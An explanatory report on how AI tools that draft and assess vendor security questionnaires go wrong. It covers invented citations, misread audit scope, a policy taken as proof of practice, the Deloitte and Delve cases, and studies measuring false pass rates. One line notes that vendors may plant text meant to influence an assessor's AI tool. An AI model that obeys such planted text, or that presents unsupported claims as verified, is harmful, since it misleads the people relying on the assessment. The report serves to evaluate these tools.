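A manager who sees a green "control met" beside the payroll provider's name can't tell from the screen whether the tool found the right page, found the wrong one, or found nothing and wrote a plausible answer. These errors have different causes, so different documents are needed to detect them. The middle column of the table below shows all that someone reading only the output would see.

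| Error | What the output states | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | "An outside firm tested the platform's defences in March (Penetration Test Report, p. 4)" | The provider's files, which include no such report |
| Real citation that does not support the claim | "The provider encrypts stored bank details (Security Policy, p. 7)" | Page 7, which covers only data moving between systems |
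| Silence read as compliance | "The provider had no security breaches last year" | The provider's incident log; the documents it sent don't mention breaches either way |
| Wrong scope | "A SOC 2 Type II report covers the provider's time-recording app" | The accountant's opinion on the app, which gives a single date |
| Outdated answer | "We store backups at two sites" | This year's system description, which lists one site |
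| Wrong person | "A court convicted one of the directors of fraud in 2019" | The company register and the court record, which give different dates of birth |
| Policy taken as practice | "Staff review access to bank details every quarter (Access Policy, p. 3)" | The records of the reviews, or the accountant's table of tests |
| Missed exception | "The accountant tested the access reviews and found no problems" | The row of that table with the missing quarter |
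| Answer that changes between runs | "Control met" | A second run, which returns "partly met" |

### Claims with nothing behind them

A language model writes false citations the same way it writes true ones, by continuing the text with what usually comes next. In security documents, a sentence about a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) usually goes on to give a date and the name of a report, so the model may supply both. Some tools prevent false file names by attaching citations themselves, from the passages they retrieved, but the model can still put an invented fact next to a real file name. A reader can at least expose an invented report quickly by looking for it in the provider's files.

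A real citation that doesn't support the claim takes longer to catch than an invented one. For example, a draft might say that a policy requires encryption for bank details both in storage and in transit, and link to the policy. The link works and the page is about encryption, but the policy requires it only while the details travel between systems. A reader who checks only that the link opens will miss the error.

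Errors can arise when a provider's documents omit information, because the omission is easily mistaken for evidence that there is no problem. If the documents never mention breaches, a tool instructed to list them will return an empty list, which the draft may turn into "no breaches". Audit reports can cause the same error. If no customer left during the audit period, the accountant can't test how the company deletes departing customers' data. The report's table may then read "no exceptions noted", followed by an explanation that the control could not be tested. A tool that picks up only the first phrase will mark the control as met although nobody has tested it.

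In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) describe a tool for assessors that they tried out at one of the Big Four accounting firms. They gave it 45 documents from one company and 240 control questions, and compared its answers with those of human analysts. The tool could answer that a control passed, that it failed, or that there was no evidence. In the final version they treated "no evidence" as a fail, reasoning that a vendor that met a control would normally have a document about it. If the vendor meets the control but the document is missing, the result is a false alarm, which is usually safer than a false pass. But one of their methods, which split documents by topic instead of length, often led the tool to report no evidence even when supporting passages were present. An assessor who gets "no evidence found" therefore doesn't yet know whether the vendor's documents lack the evidence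 or the search missed it.

### Evidence about the wrong thing

A scope error misstates what a genuine document covers. Suppose the employer also wants the provider's new app for recording working hours. The only audit report on the app is a SOC 2 Type I dated 30 June, but the employer's tool describes it as a Type II. Panorays' *The Need for Speed in TPRM*, a blog post from a company that sells assessment software, gives the same mistake as an example but cites no real case.

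A tool could easily make this mistake because both types of report describe controls in nearly the same words, so a search for "access reviews" retrieves similar passages from either. The distinguishing details are on other pages. The opinion gives a single date in a Type I report and a period in a Type II, and only a Type II has a table of test results. If the search returns the description of a control without the opinion, the model has no basis for identifying the report type and may label a Type I as a Type II. The employer would then believe that an accountant had tested the app's access reviews over several months, when the accountant had only judged them well designed on 30 June.

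A tool can also attach one product's report to another product, or claim that the accountant tested a subcontractor that the report excludes. The payroll provider, for example, rents its servers from a hosting company that the accountant did not test. A draft stating that "independent auditors have tested physical security at the data centre" may be based only on the provider's own description of its host. A reviewer could find this error by checking the passage that lists excluded suppliers, and the hosting company's own SOC 2 report could supply the missing evidence.

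Roman and colleagues' tool made the opposite error, failing vendors on controls that a cloud provider performed for them. Human analysts had passed those vendors because the cloud provider complied. Adding worked examples to the model's instructions brought its judgements closer to the analysts'. But the analysts' rule is sound only if someone has confirmed that the cloud provider's evidence covers the control. A tool that learns the rule from a few examples could apply it without that confirmation and wrongly pass vendors.

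A drafted answer may have been correct when it was written but is now outdated. For example, a provider may have moved its backups to a single site in the spring, while its answer library still lists "two sites" from last autumn. The tool reuses the old answer because the new question matches the old one almost word for word. The draft doesn't show how old the answer is unless the tool prints the date a person last confirmed it. An answer can also become outdated when nothing has changed at the vendor. In a sample entry from the test set that Roman and colleagues used, the analyst had to confirm that the vendor had reviewed its incident policy within the past 12 months, and recorded a pass based on a review in March 2023. The same evidence would have supported a fail by April 2024.

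In adverse-news screening, the usual error is confusing two people who share a name. The tool finds an article about a fraud conviction, and the draft links to it because the name matches one of the provider's directors. The story is real but is about someone else. A language model can make the error harder to spot by merging the two people into one profile, for instance "the director, a former car dealer convicted in 2019, joined the provider in 2021", so the reader no longer sees two records that might disagree. A company register often gives at least part of a director's date of birth, which the assessor can compare with the age in the article or the court file.

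### Evidence read wrongly

Perhaps the most natural error for these tools is to treat a policy as proof of practice, because policies and questionnaires use similar words. "Staff must review access rights quarterly" closely resembles the question about access reviews, while the accountant's table might just read "Q3: no records available". A search for similar meaning therefore tends to rank the policy above the table.

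People make the same substitution. In the sample entry in *CTRAG*, the question is whether the vendor's procedures ensure that staff have roles in responding to a security incident. The analyst passed the vendor because its procedure names those roles and someone had recently reviewed it. That may be the right answer to a question about procedures, but it doesn't show that the named people would know what to do during an incident, and neither would a tool that agreed with the analyst every time.

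The tool can miss an exception even when it has the accountant's results. The search may return the clean overall opinion instead of the results table, or part of the table without the control's name. The model can also receive the right passage and misjudge it. Roman and colleagues found that the relevant text was often present when the tool disagreed with the analysts, and that some models flagged few of the recorded failures until they were given worked examples. Many of the failures they missed came back as "no evidence", which leaves a gap that someone could notice, unlike a failure reported as a pass.

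Many tools choose each fragment of text with some randomness, so the same question about the same files can produce "control met" on Monday and "partly met" on Tuesday. Rewording the question, uploading another file or updating the model can also change the answer. The manager sees only one run and can't tell from it that another would differ. A second run can show that the answers vary, but someone still has to open the evidence to find out which is right. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because five runs can all give the same wrong answer if the search misses the accountant's table every time.

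### The respondent's errors and the assessor's

When a vendor's tool makes one of these errors, the vendor sends a customer an untrue statement and is legally exposed. An error by the assessor's tool lets a weak vendor pass or delays a sound one. Reused answers are mainly a problem for vendors and mistaken identities mainly for assessors, but either side's tool can treat a policy as proof that the vendor follows it.

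Respondents are better placed than assessors to catch their errors. A respondent who doubts "every quarter" can ask the colleague who runs the reviews. The assessor has only what the provider sent and what others have published, and a follow-up question may take weeks to answer.

Assessors also get a skewed picture of their tool's errors. If the tool wrongly fails a provider, the provider's sales staff will object and send the missing document, but if it wrongly passes one, nobody has a reason to complain. An employer that judges the tool by disputes will therefore mostly see false alarms. It may conclude that the tool is too strict and loosen it, which would cause more of the errors that nobody reports.

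### When one tool answers and another reads

Suppose neither side checks the answer about access reviews. The provider's tool retrieves the access policy and drafts "Yes, every quarter", and the provider sends this with the policy attached. The employer's tool then searches the provider's documents for support. Because the answer repeats what the policy says, the policy is the closest match, and the tool marks the answer as supported. The manager now sees an answer, a document that supports it and an assessment that marks it as supported, but all three rest on the same sentence in the policy.

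The chance that an untrue answer gets through both tools is

P(untrue and accepted) = P(untrue) × P(accepted | untrue)

where the last term is the chance that the employer's tool accepts an answer, given that the answer is untrue. To take some invented figures, suppose the provider's tool gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the employer's tool normally misses one wrong answer in five. If the two tools fail for unrelated reasons, about 2 of the 10 wrong answers get through. But if both favour policies over test results, the employer's tool will tend to miss exactly the answers that the provider's tool got wrong, and perhaps 8 of the 10 get through. Testing the employer's tool on a general mixture of errors would not reveal this, because its miss rate depends on why the answers are wrong.

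Each restatement of a provider's answer can drop a qualification. "The policy requires quarterly reviews" becomes "we review access quarterly", then "control met", then "low risk". At renewal, the provider's tool offers the same answer again because the last customer accepted it. The employer's tool compares it with last year's file and reports no change, even though nobody has looked at any record of a review.

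Two tools can catch each other's errors if they start from different documents. If the employer's tool extracts the exceptions from the accountant's table before it processes the questionnaire, the missing quarter will conflict with the questionnaire's "every quarter", and the tool can flag the conflict for a person. This still depends on the documents being truthful. The assessed party writes most of what the assessor's tool reads, and may include text meant to influence the tool.

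### Documented incidents

A well-documented case of false references comes from a government consultancy report, not a vendor review. The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000 for a report on its welfare compliance system, which it published in July 2025. According to AP, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, said he had alerted the media that the report was "full of fabricated references". A deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote to Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for a response by the end of the day.

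In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) found that the errors in Deloitte's report included three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The revised version dropped more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. Deloitte also disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a hosted language-model service. AP and Paoli (2025) do not state as fact that AI caused the errors, which they call "apparent" and "alleged" AI errors.

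Fortune (2025) quotes Deloitte's statement that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. If so, the findings never depended on those references, and readers who took them as support were mistaken. False references are among the easiest errors to expose because anyone can look them up, yet the Australian report was published with them. The Fortune article also covers a second case, a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

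The main 2026 case in vendor assessment concerns Delve, a US start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other certifications. In *Delve*, the anonymous deepdelver (2026) accuses the company of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Corporate Compliance Insights describes deepdelver as a group of former customers who compared notes. Delve's founders deny the allegations.

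The accusation relies largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports. deepdelver searched 494 SOC 2 drafts and found the same sentence about endpoint security in 493 of them. That alone proves little, because companies often describe their systems from a template. The claims about the auditors' part of the reports are more serious. Drafts for customers who had not yet described their systems allegedly already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions. According to all 259 Type II drafts, the auditor could not test the same four controls, including one that was untestable because no customer had left during the period. In every one of these drafts, the conclusion on cyber insurance was about the absence of incidents rather than insurance.

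Delve's chief executive told customers that their audit reports were still valid. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's coverage adds that Delve described its templates as starting points, promised to remove substandard audit firms and offered free re-audits. The chief executive also conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. On the templates, deepdelver had already compared one customer's draft with the final report and claimed that they differed only in the auditor's digital signature.

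According to deepdelver, the product contained hardly any AI and ran on pre-filled forms, so language models were not the main cause if the allegations are true. The case still matters for assessors who use AI, because a tool that reads one such report would find a clean opinion and a complete table of tests, with nothing to contradict them. Another vendor's report with the same sentences would expose the problem, but a tool that handles one vendor at a time never compares the two. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to ask who performed the audit and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest, and to be suspicious when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them.

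In deepdelver's account, the author's employer, a Delve customer, put its own customers' security questionnaires into Delve's AI tool, which answered about 70% of the questions. The tool drew on ready-made policies that the company had adopted but not followed. Its answers included claims of central management of staff devices, a 200-hour penetration test and regular practice at restoring backups. The author says these claims were false and that the company knew it but kept quiet. Some customers then asked for the penetration test report, which did not exist. The company lost several deals as its security reviews dragged on. Having a respondent check the answers for accuracy would not have solved this problem, because the company already knew they were untrue.

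This coverage includes no public case of harm traced to an AI-drafted vendor assessment. The lost deals come closest, but they are one anonymous author's account, and the vendor bore the loss. AIChief reports that LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, had obtained two certifications through Delve before malware compromised its open-source version, but gives no evidence that the certifications led to the compromise. The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, because investigators may never ask after a breach whether an AI tool drafted the assessment.

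## How often the tools are wrong: the measured evidence

Published incidents show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody counts the drafts that were right. To measure an error rate, researchers run the tool on questions that people have already answered, using the same documents, and count the disagreements.

An assessor's tool can make two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish. The false pass rate is the share of unmet controls that the tool marks as met. The false alarm rate is the share of met controls that it marks as unmet. Suppose an employer asks a payroll provider about 170 controls, and the provider fails to meet 17 of them. A tool that marked all 170 as met would be 90% accurate but have a false pass rate of 100%.

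### A tool tried at an accounting firm

The Big Four trial by Roman and colleagues is the most informative test because it compared a tool's assessments of real documents with analysts' assessments. They tested five models from OpenAI and Google and varied the length of the retrieved passages from 200 to 3,000 characters.

When passages were just 200 characters long, the tool found something to judge for only about 22% of the controls, although the documents held evidence on about 80%.

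Longer passages fixed part of that problem, but the tool still missed most failures when the model received only the question and the passages. In its best setting, GPT-4 found 30% of the controls that the analysts had marked as failed. In one setting, Gemini Flash was right every time it reported a failure, but it reported only 7 of the 40. Its precision (the share of reported failures that are real) was 100%, and its recall (the share of real failures that the tool reports) was 18%. An assessor who checked only the reported failures would have found no errors, even though the tool had missed 33 failures.

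Roman and colleagues then added worked examples to the instructions, showing how an analyst would decide awkward cases. With 800-character passages, GPT-4's recall for failed controls rose to 55%, from between 10% and 23%. Gemini Flash's recall rose to about 53%, from at most 18%. Finally, they counted every "no evidence" answer as a failure, which gave GPT-4 a precision of 71.9% and a recall of 85.3%.

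The paper reports percentages, but they are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. GPT-4's results fit a test of 183 controls:

| | Analysts: not met | Analysts: met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: not met | 64 | 25 | 89 |
| Tool: met | 11 | 83 | 94 |
| Total | 75 | 108 | 183 |

The tool's precision was 64 out of 89 and its recall was 64 out of 75. It passed 11 of the 75 controls that the analysts had not accepted, a false pass rate of 15%, and flagged 25 of the 108 that they had accepted, a false alarm rate of 23%. A manager who read only the 94 passes would have wrongly accepted those 11 controls, or 12% of the passes.

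Recall rose from 55% to 85% because "no evidence" was counted as failure, not because the tool got better at finding failures. The change reclassified 58 of the tool's answers but left its 94 passes as they were, including the 11 that were wrong. It also widened the target from the 40 controls labelled as failures to 75, by adding the 35 labelled as lacking evidence. The main drawback was more false alarms. The published percentages imply that at least 18 of the 25 false alarms started as "no evidence" answers about controls that the company met. They also imply that the tool passed at least 4 controls for which the analysts had found no evidence, and these are among the 11 false passes.

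These figures come from the best combination of model and settings. The same reconstruction works for the others, all with worked examples and with "no evidence" counted as failure:

| Model and passage length | False passes, of 75 | False alarms, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 800 characters | 11 (15%) | 25 (23%) |
| GPT-4, 1,600 characters | 19 (25%) | 24 (22%) |
| GPT-4, 3,000 characters | 21 (28%) | 33 (31%) |
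| GPT-4o, 800 characters | 17 (23%) | 33 (31%) |
| Gemini Flash, 800 characters | 23 (31%) | 34 (31%) |
| Gemini Pro, 800 characters | 24 (32%) | 24 (22%) |

Doubling the passage length raised GPT-4's false passes from 11 to 19 when it was given worked examples. Without them, GPT-4 found more failures in longer passages. A customer therefore can't infer a tool's error rate from the name of its model, because the seller could change the false pass rate by adjusting a setting the customer never sees.

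### How far those numbers carry

Results on a new vendor are likely to be worse, mainly because Roman and colleagues tuned the tool on the same controls they used to test it. They wrote the worked examples after studying its mistakes on these controls, chose the best settings by comparing scores on them, and kept no separate set for the final test. Less seriously, the paper describes 240 controls but reports results for 183, and the missing 57 may have been easier or harder than the rest. It also describes the analysts' labels as simply pass or fail, although the scoring uses a third label for 35 controls.

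The sample is also small, and all 75 unmet controls come from one company. Even if they had been selected at random, 11 misses would be compatible with an actual false pass rate from about 8% to 24%.

Roman and colleagues also report that the tool cut reviewers' manual effort by about 60%, but they give no breakdown of the hours. PwC, one of the Big Four, helps fund the research centre that supported the work and supplied computing services for it. The figure may still be right, but it isn't a reliable basis for a customer's budget.

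The age of the models pulls in the other direction. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably misread fewer passages.

The share of unmet controls matters as well when someone applies these rates elsewhere. The analysts had put 41% of the tested controls in the unmet group, which is a lot. If u is the share of a vendor's controls that are unmet, m the false pass rate and a the false alarm rate, then the share of the tool's passes that are wrong is

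wrong passes = u × m / (u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − a))

With the tested company's numbers, this gives the 12% above. For the payroll provider that fails 17 of 170 questions, the same tool would produce about 120 passes, and two or three of them (2%) would be wrong. It would also mark about 50 controls as not met, about 35 of them wrongly. The tool is equally likely to miss a failure in both cases. A seller who tests it on well-run vendors can truthfully advertise that 98% of its passes are correct, but an employer with a weak vendor would learn little from that number.

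### Small models on real policies

Some companies won't send a vendor's confidential documents to an outside AI service, so they need a model that runs on their own machines. Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models in *ReCon*. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ran on a desktop computer without a dedicated graphics processor.

The test used three real sets of company policies and the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022, a standard that describes security controls. Certified auditors had already judged whether each set covered each control. One set covered all 93, another 55, and the third 21, so 169 of the 279 judgments were "covered" and 110 were "not covered".

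The question was only whether a written policy covers the control, not whether staff follow it, so the task is easier than the employer's.

Negi and colleagues rank the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of covered controls that the model passes and the share of uncovered controls that it flags. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The best model, the larger version of Granite 4.1, scored 75.0%, and four of the eight models scored below 60%.

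Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to false passes and false alarms, so it doesn't show which kind a model makes. The paper's other statistics do. It also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four kinds of right and wrong answer in one number. If the three policy sets are pooled, only one pair of error rates fits all three figures for a given model. For the larger Granite 4.1, passing 92% of the covered controls and flagging 58% of the uncovered ones reproduces the published 75.0%, 0.528 and 0.548. The same calculation gives these estimates:

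| Model | Balanced accuracy | False pass rate, estimated | False alarm rate, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion parameters | 75.0% | 42% | 8% |
| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | 73.4% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 | 64.4% | 58% | 13% |
| Phi-4 | 59.9% | 1% | 80% |
| Mistral | 54.6% | 90% | 1% |

The top-ranked model missed about two in five of the gaps that the auditors had found. The smaller model from the same family ranked second but missed fewer. Mistral and Phi-4 had middling scores for opposite reasons, since Mistral passed nearly everything and Phi-4 flagged nearly everything. An employer that fears false passes would be safer with Phi-4 than with the top-ranked model, but it would save little work because its assessors would have to reopen four in five of the controls that were fine.

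The instructions may explain part of this. Negi and colleagues gave all the models the same general prompt, and a stricter version told them to answer "non-conformity" when uncertain. They note that this gave weaker models an answer they could easily fall back on. The larger Granite's agreement with the auditors also varied between about 76% and 81% when only the search components changed.

The paper's error analysis describes a mistake that a reader could easily overlook. The prompt contained both the standard's requirement and passages from the company's policy, and many of the models mistook the requirement for the policy. One model reported that a policy covered data masking (hiding sensitive values from people who don't need them) when only the requirement mentioned it. The paper illustrates this with just two controls, so it doesn't show how often the confusion happens.

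The models also returned a confidence score with each verdict, but the scores didn't help identify the errors. In one pattern, every "not met" came with a score of 30 and every "met" with 90 or 95. Another model, Gemma 3, gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. If an assessor had seen "met, 95% confident" beside the payroll provider's access reviews, the 95% would have added no information. This evidence again comes from small models and two controls, but before using a tool's confidence scores to decide what a person reads, a customer should ask for evidence that they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

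### Rating a partner's answers

Many tools propose a risk rating as well as a finding of "met" or "not met". Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, compared models' risk ratings with people's. They invented a mid-sized technology company that wants to become a business partner and wrote its answers to 18 security questions. They made the answers favourable, with a few admitted limits, because they had learned from real assessments that partners tend to describe themselves this way. Fifty professionals and five models then rated the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Each model rated every answer five times, in separate conversations, and the study uses the averages.

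People's ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94. The two sets of ratings still rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so if a model rated every answer exactly two points lower than people did, the correlation would be 1.

That matters once a company sets a cut-off. Suppose the employer sends any answer rated 4 or higher to a specialist. These are the four answers that would reach the cut-off on the people's average or on at least one model's:

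| What the partner answered | People | ChatGPT 5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Scout | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 2: its software inventory covers about 85% of what it uses | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Question 7: it scans for known weaknesses monthly | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Question 14: staff take security training once a year | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
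| Question 15: it evaluates its own suppliers once a year | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Average of all 18 answers | 3.60 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.69 |

When the cut-off is applied to the people's average ratings, questions 2, 7 and 15 go to the specialist. With ratings from DeepSeek, Llama or Claude, no questions do. With Gemini's ratings, only question 2 does, and with ChatGPT's, questions 2, 7 and 14 do. The order of the models' ratings is more useful than their level. If the employer instead took the three questions each model rated highest, question 2 would be included for all five models and question 15 for four of them. A cut-off that suits the employer's staff is therefore unsafe for a model unless someone has first compared the staff's and the model's ratings of the same answers.

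The models rated risk lower than people did, but Pinto and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that the models "underestimate" it. The partner is fictional, so there is no breach, audit or expert consensus to check the ratings against, and either group might be nearer the truth. On the first question, the partner reported an asset inventory that is about 98% complete. People gave this 3.7 on average and the models between 0.6 and 1.8. An assessor might sensibly choose 4 after learning to distrust such figures, or 1 if they believe them.

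The people also disagreed widely with each other. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44, so the models' average was about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the people's average. Many individual assessors would have been further from that average than the models were. Ratings also differed by seniority. On the software inventory, senior staff and specialists averaged 6.2 and everyone else 4.3, a wider gap than the overall one between people and models.

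Pinto and colleagues write that every model differed significantly from the less senior group, but one of their tables contradicts this for ChatGPT. The table gives averages of 2.92 and 3.12 and a p-value of 0.32, so a difference at least this large would be unsurprising if there were no real difference. ChatGPT rated 7 of the 18 answers as riskier than the less senior group did. The claim that people gave higher ratings than the models on every question is also wrong for a few individual ratings, such as Gemini's 5.8 for the software inventory.

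The study still shows that four of the five models gave much lower ratings than either group of people, and that all five gave lower ratings than senior staff. A company that wants to keep its senior assessors' standard should expect lower ratings from these models, at least with a plain prompt like the one used here. However, only 21 of the 50 people in the group called experts worked in information security, and three were interns. EVA Cybersec, a security company, supported the study financially.

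The study also provided no evidence to check the answers against, so every rater would have given a false "we scan monthly" the same rating as a true one. It therefore did not test whether a model would notice that a SOC 2 report contradicts an answer.

### What specialists thought of a complete draft

A long written assessment is harder to score than a rating or verdict. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, asked specialists for their opinions instead. They studied self-driving forestry machines rather than a vendor, but the task is similar in that it involves reading many documents and describing what could go wrong. The researchers gave Llama 2, a small model from 2023, a search over 33 documents and showed the resulting assessment to 12 safety and security specialists, who also used the tool themselves for 10 to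 15 minutes.

None of the 12 rated the assessment as trustworthy. Eight found parts of it inaccurate, and nine said it lacked information they would expect, such as a description of the system. The numerical risk scores seemed arbitrary to them, and the reasoning behind the scores was missing or made no sense. But seven thought that parts such as the list of likely attackers were right and could have appeared in a real assessment.

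Ten of the 12 would nevertheless use the tool to support their work, though many of them had a different use in mind. Nine liked the idea of having the model criticise an assessment that a person had already written. Specialists might lose a few minutes to an objection the model invented, but an invented fact in a draft may end up in the file. Three pointed out that checking unreliable output creates extra work.

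These findings don't give an error rate. The specialists judged one document about one project, and Gültekin and colleagues ran each prompt five times and picked the most representative response, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. The willingness to use the tool is also a stated intention after a short trial. But the study shows that experienced people can find a draft both useful and untrustworthy, so a survey showing that staff like a tool is not evidence that its drafts are correct.

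### The missing comparison with people

All of these error rates depend on the human answers being correct. Roman and colleagues put the analysts' labels through a second stage of quality control, but they didn't measure how often two analysts working separately would agree. If 5% of the 183 labels were wrong, that would be about nine controls, almost as many as the 11 false passes. Some of the errors counted against the tool could then be the analysts' errors, and some of the answers counted as correct could be mistakes that both made.

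Without a human false pass rate for comparison, it is also hard to say whether the tool's 15% rate is bad. If careful analysts miss 5% of unmet controls, the tool is much worse than they are, but if tired or hurried analysts miss 25%, it may be better. The spread of ratings in Pinto and colleagues' work suggests that the human error rate is well above zero wherever judgement is involved, but disagreeing about risk is different from missing an exception in an audit report.

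A fair test would give the same documents to the tool and to a second group of assessors working under normal time pressure, and withhold the first group's answers from both. A third group would then settle each disagreement by checking the evidence. This is expensive because each control would need several people, but a company could do it for 50 controls from an old file.

The studies also don't measure how a leading 2026 model handles a full set of vendor evidence. Pinto and colleagues tested leading 2025 models but gave them no documents to read. The studies with real documents used either small models or models from 2023 and 2024. A better model should make some of the errors above less often, such as confusing the requirement with the policy or misjudging a plainly relevant passage. It won't reduce others, such as missing an exception because the search never returned the table.

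### What sellers mean by accuracy

On the respondent's side, buyers often hear about a tool's fill rate, the share of questions for which it enters an answer. Close (2026), in *How AI accuracy affects security questionnaire deal velocity*, warns that the fill rate is almost no guide to quality, since a tool could fill every field and get only 60% right. Close writes for Wolfia, which sells a competing tool, but the point holds regardless of who makes it.

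A seller that competes on fill rate has a reason to make its tool guess. For example, one hypothetical tool might answer all 170 of the payroll provider's questions and get 102 right. Another might answer 120, get 114 right, and return "no evidence found" for the other 50. The first tool has the higher fill rate, 100% against 71%, but it leaves 68 wrong answers unmarked among the correct ones. The second leaves 6, and the respondent knows which 50 questions still need answers.

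Close prefers first-pass accuracy, the share of answers that need no human correction before the vendor sends them. Wolfia claims 85% or more on two standard questionnaires for customers whose stored documents are well maintained. The article doesn't give the number of questionnaires tested or the method, although it advises buyers to ask every seller for both. The figure also excludes customers with poorly maintained documents, whose tools are most likely to go wrong. According to Close, 85% is the level below which correcting drafts takes longer than writing the answers from scratch.

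Even if the claimed 85% accuracy is right, a tool would get 25 or 26 answers wrong on the shorter version of the SIG questionnaire, which has about 170 questions, and about 39 on the CAIQ, which has about 260. The tool doesn't mark which answers are wrong, unless it also abstains reliably.

There is a subtler problem if a seller counts the corrections that its customers make. An error that nobody notices then counts as an accurate answer. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong and c the catch rate, the share of those errors that the human check finds. Leaving aside edits of style, the measured figure would be

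measured first-pass accuracy = 1 − e × c

Corrections are easy to count, but the count depends on the respondents who review the drafts as much as on the tool. If 20% of the drafts are wrong and respondents find half of the errors, the seller can report 90% accuracy. If they stop reading the drafts, the seller can report 100%. Respondents can also lower the figure by rewording correct sentences, because those changes are counted as errors.

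Accuracy scores also depend on whether answers are checked against a company's documents or its actual practice. Close gives the example of a company whose policy promises to report incidents within 24 hours, but whose staff have taken 48 hours for the past year. A test that compares answers with documents would mark "24 hours" as correct, although the customer would receive a false statement.

Some developers use only software, not human judges, to score the answers. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) show in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this can go badly wrong. Their system answers questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, using small models that a firm could run itself. Like a respondent, it has to find the relevant passage among thousands and write an answer from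 it.

A standard keyword search found 68% of the relevant passages in its first ten results. The paper's own search found 77% after three stages of tuning, so nearly a quarter of the relevant passages still did not reach the model.

For the written answers they used an automatic score, RePASs, which combines three measurements:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the source passages support the answer's sentences, C measures how strongly the passages contradict them, and O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers. Deußer and colleagues also ran two of the models without the passages. The resulting answers cited nothing, misstated obligations and left out conditions. Both models scored 0.011 lower than they had with the passages, one of them falling from 0.668 to 0.657.

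The components explain why. Without passages, the first model's coverage of obligations fell from 0.301 to 0.169, as it should have. But its contradiction score also fell, from 0.189 to 0.081, and a lower contradiction score counts in an answer's favour. A vague answer makes so few specific claims that hardly anything can contradict it. In a security questionnaire, "we follow industry best practice for access control" would benefit in the same way, while an answer that names a quarter and a number of reviews contains details the software could flag as contradictions.

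A buyer can test a score like this by asking what the tool scores without any documents. If the score barely changes, it measures fluent writing about security. To get a useful figure, the buyer could pick 100 random questions from its own past questionnaires, have someone who runs the controls establish the true answers before seeing any drafts, and then count the tool's wrong, blank and correct answers separately.

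## When a draft can go unreviewed and when a human check is required

Whether a person should check a draft depends on the tool's measured error rate, how much harm an error would do, how likely a check is to find it, and how much work the check takes. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time may be good enough for notes that help an assessor navigate a SOC 2 report, but far too unreliable for a statement that the vendor signs.

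### Weighing a check against the loss it prevents

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if someone uses a wrong output, d the catch rate, and c the cost of one check. If nobody checks, the company loses p × L on average. If someone does, the company pays c and still suffers from the errors that the check misses, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

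which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

In the best setting that Roman and colleagues tested, 11 of the tool's 94 passes were wrong, so p is 11/94, or 11.7%. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes of an assessor's time at $60 an hour, so that c is $15, and that it finds 70% of the errors. Both figures are assumptions. Checking a pass then pays once a wrong one would cost more than 15 / (0.117 × 0.7), or about $183. The same assumptions give these thresholds for other error rates:

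| Output | Chance that it is wrong | Checking pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| "Not met", in Roman and colleagues' test | 28% | $76 |
| "Met", in the same test | 11.7% | $183 |
| "Met", for a payroll provider that fails 17 of 170 controls | 2.1% | about $1,030 |
| Any output | 1% | $2,143 |
| Any output | 0.1% | $21,429 |

Each threshold also equals the cost of finding one error. Checking all 94 passes would cost $1,410 and find, on average, 7.7 of the 11 wrong ones, or $183 per error found.

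If a wrong pass would cost $500, checking saves money as long as the assessor catches at least about 26% of the errors. The company therefore doesn't need to know whether the true catch rate is 60% or 80%, but it does need to know that the rate isn't close to zero.

The idea comes from research on pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs such as images into classes. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for such a program to reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's program rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds a fixed penalty c for rejecting it. If every error causes the same loss L, the program rejects when p × L > c, which is the rule above with a catch rate of 100%.

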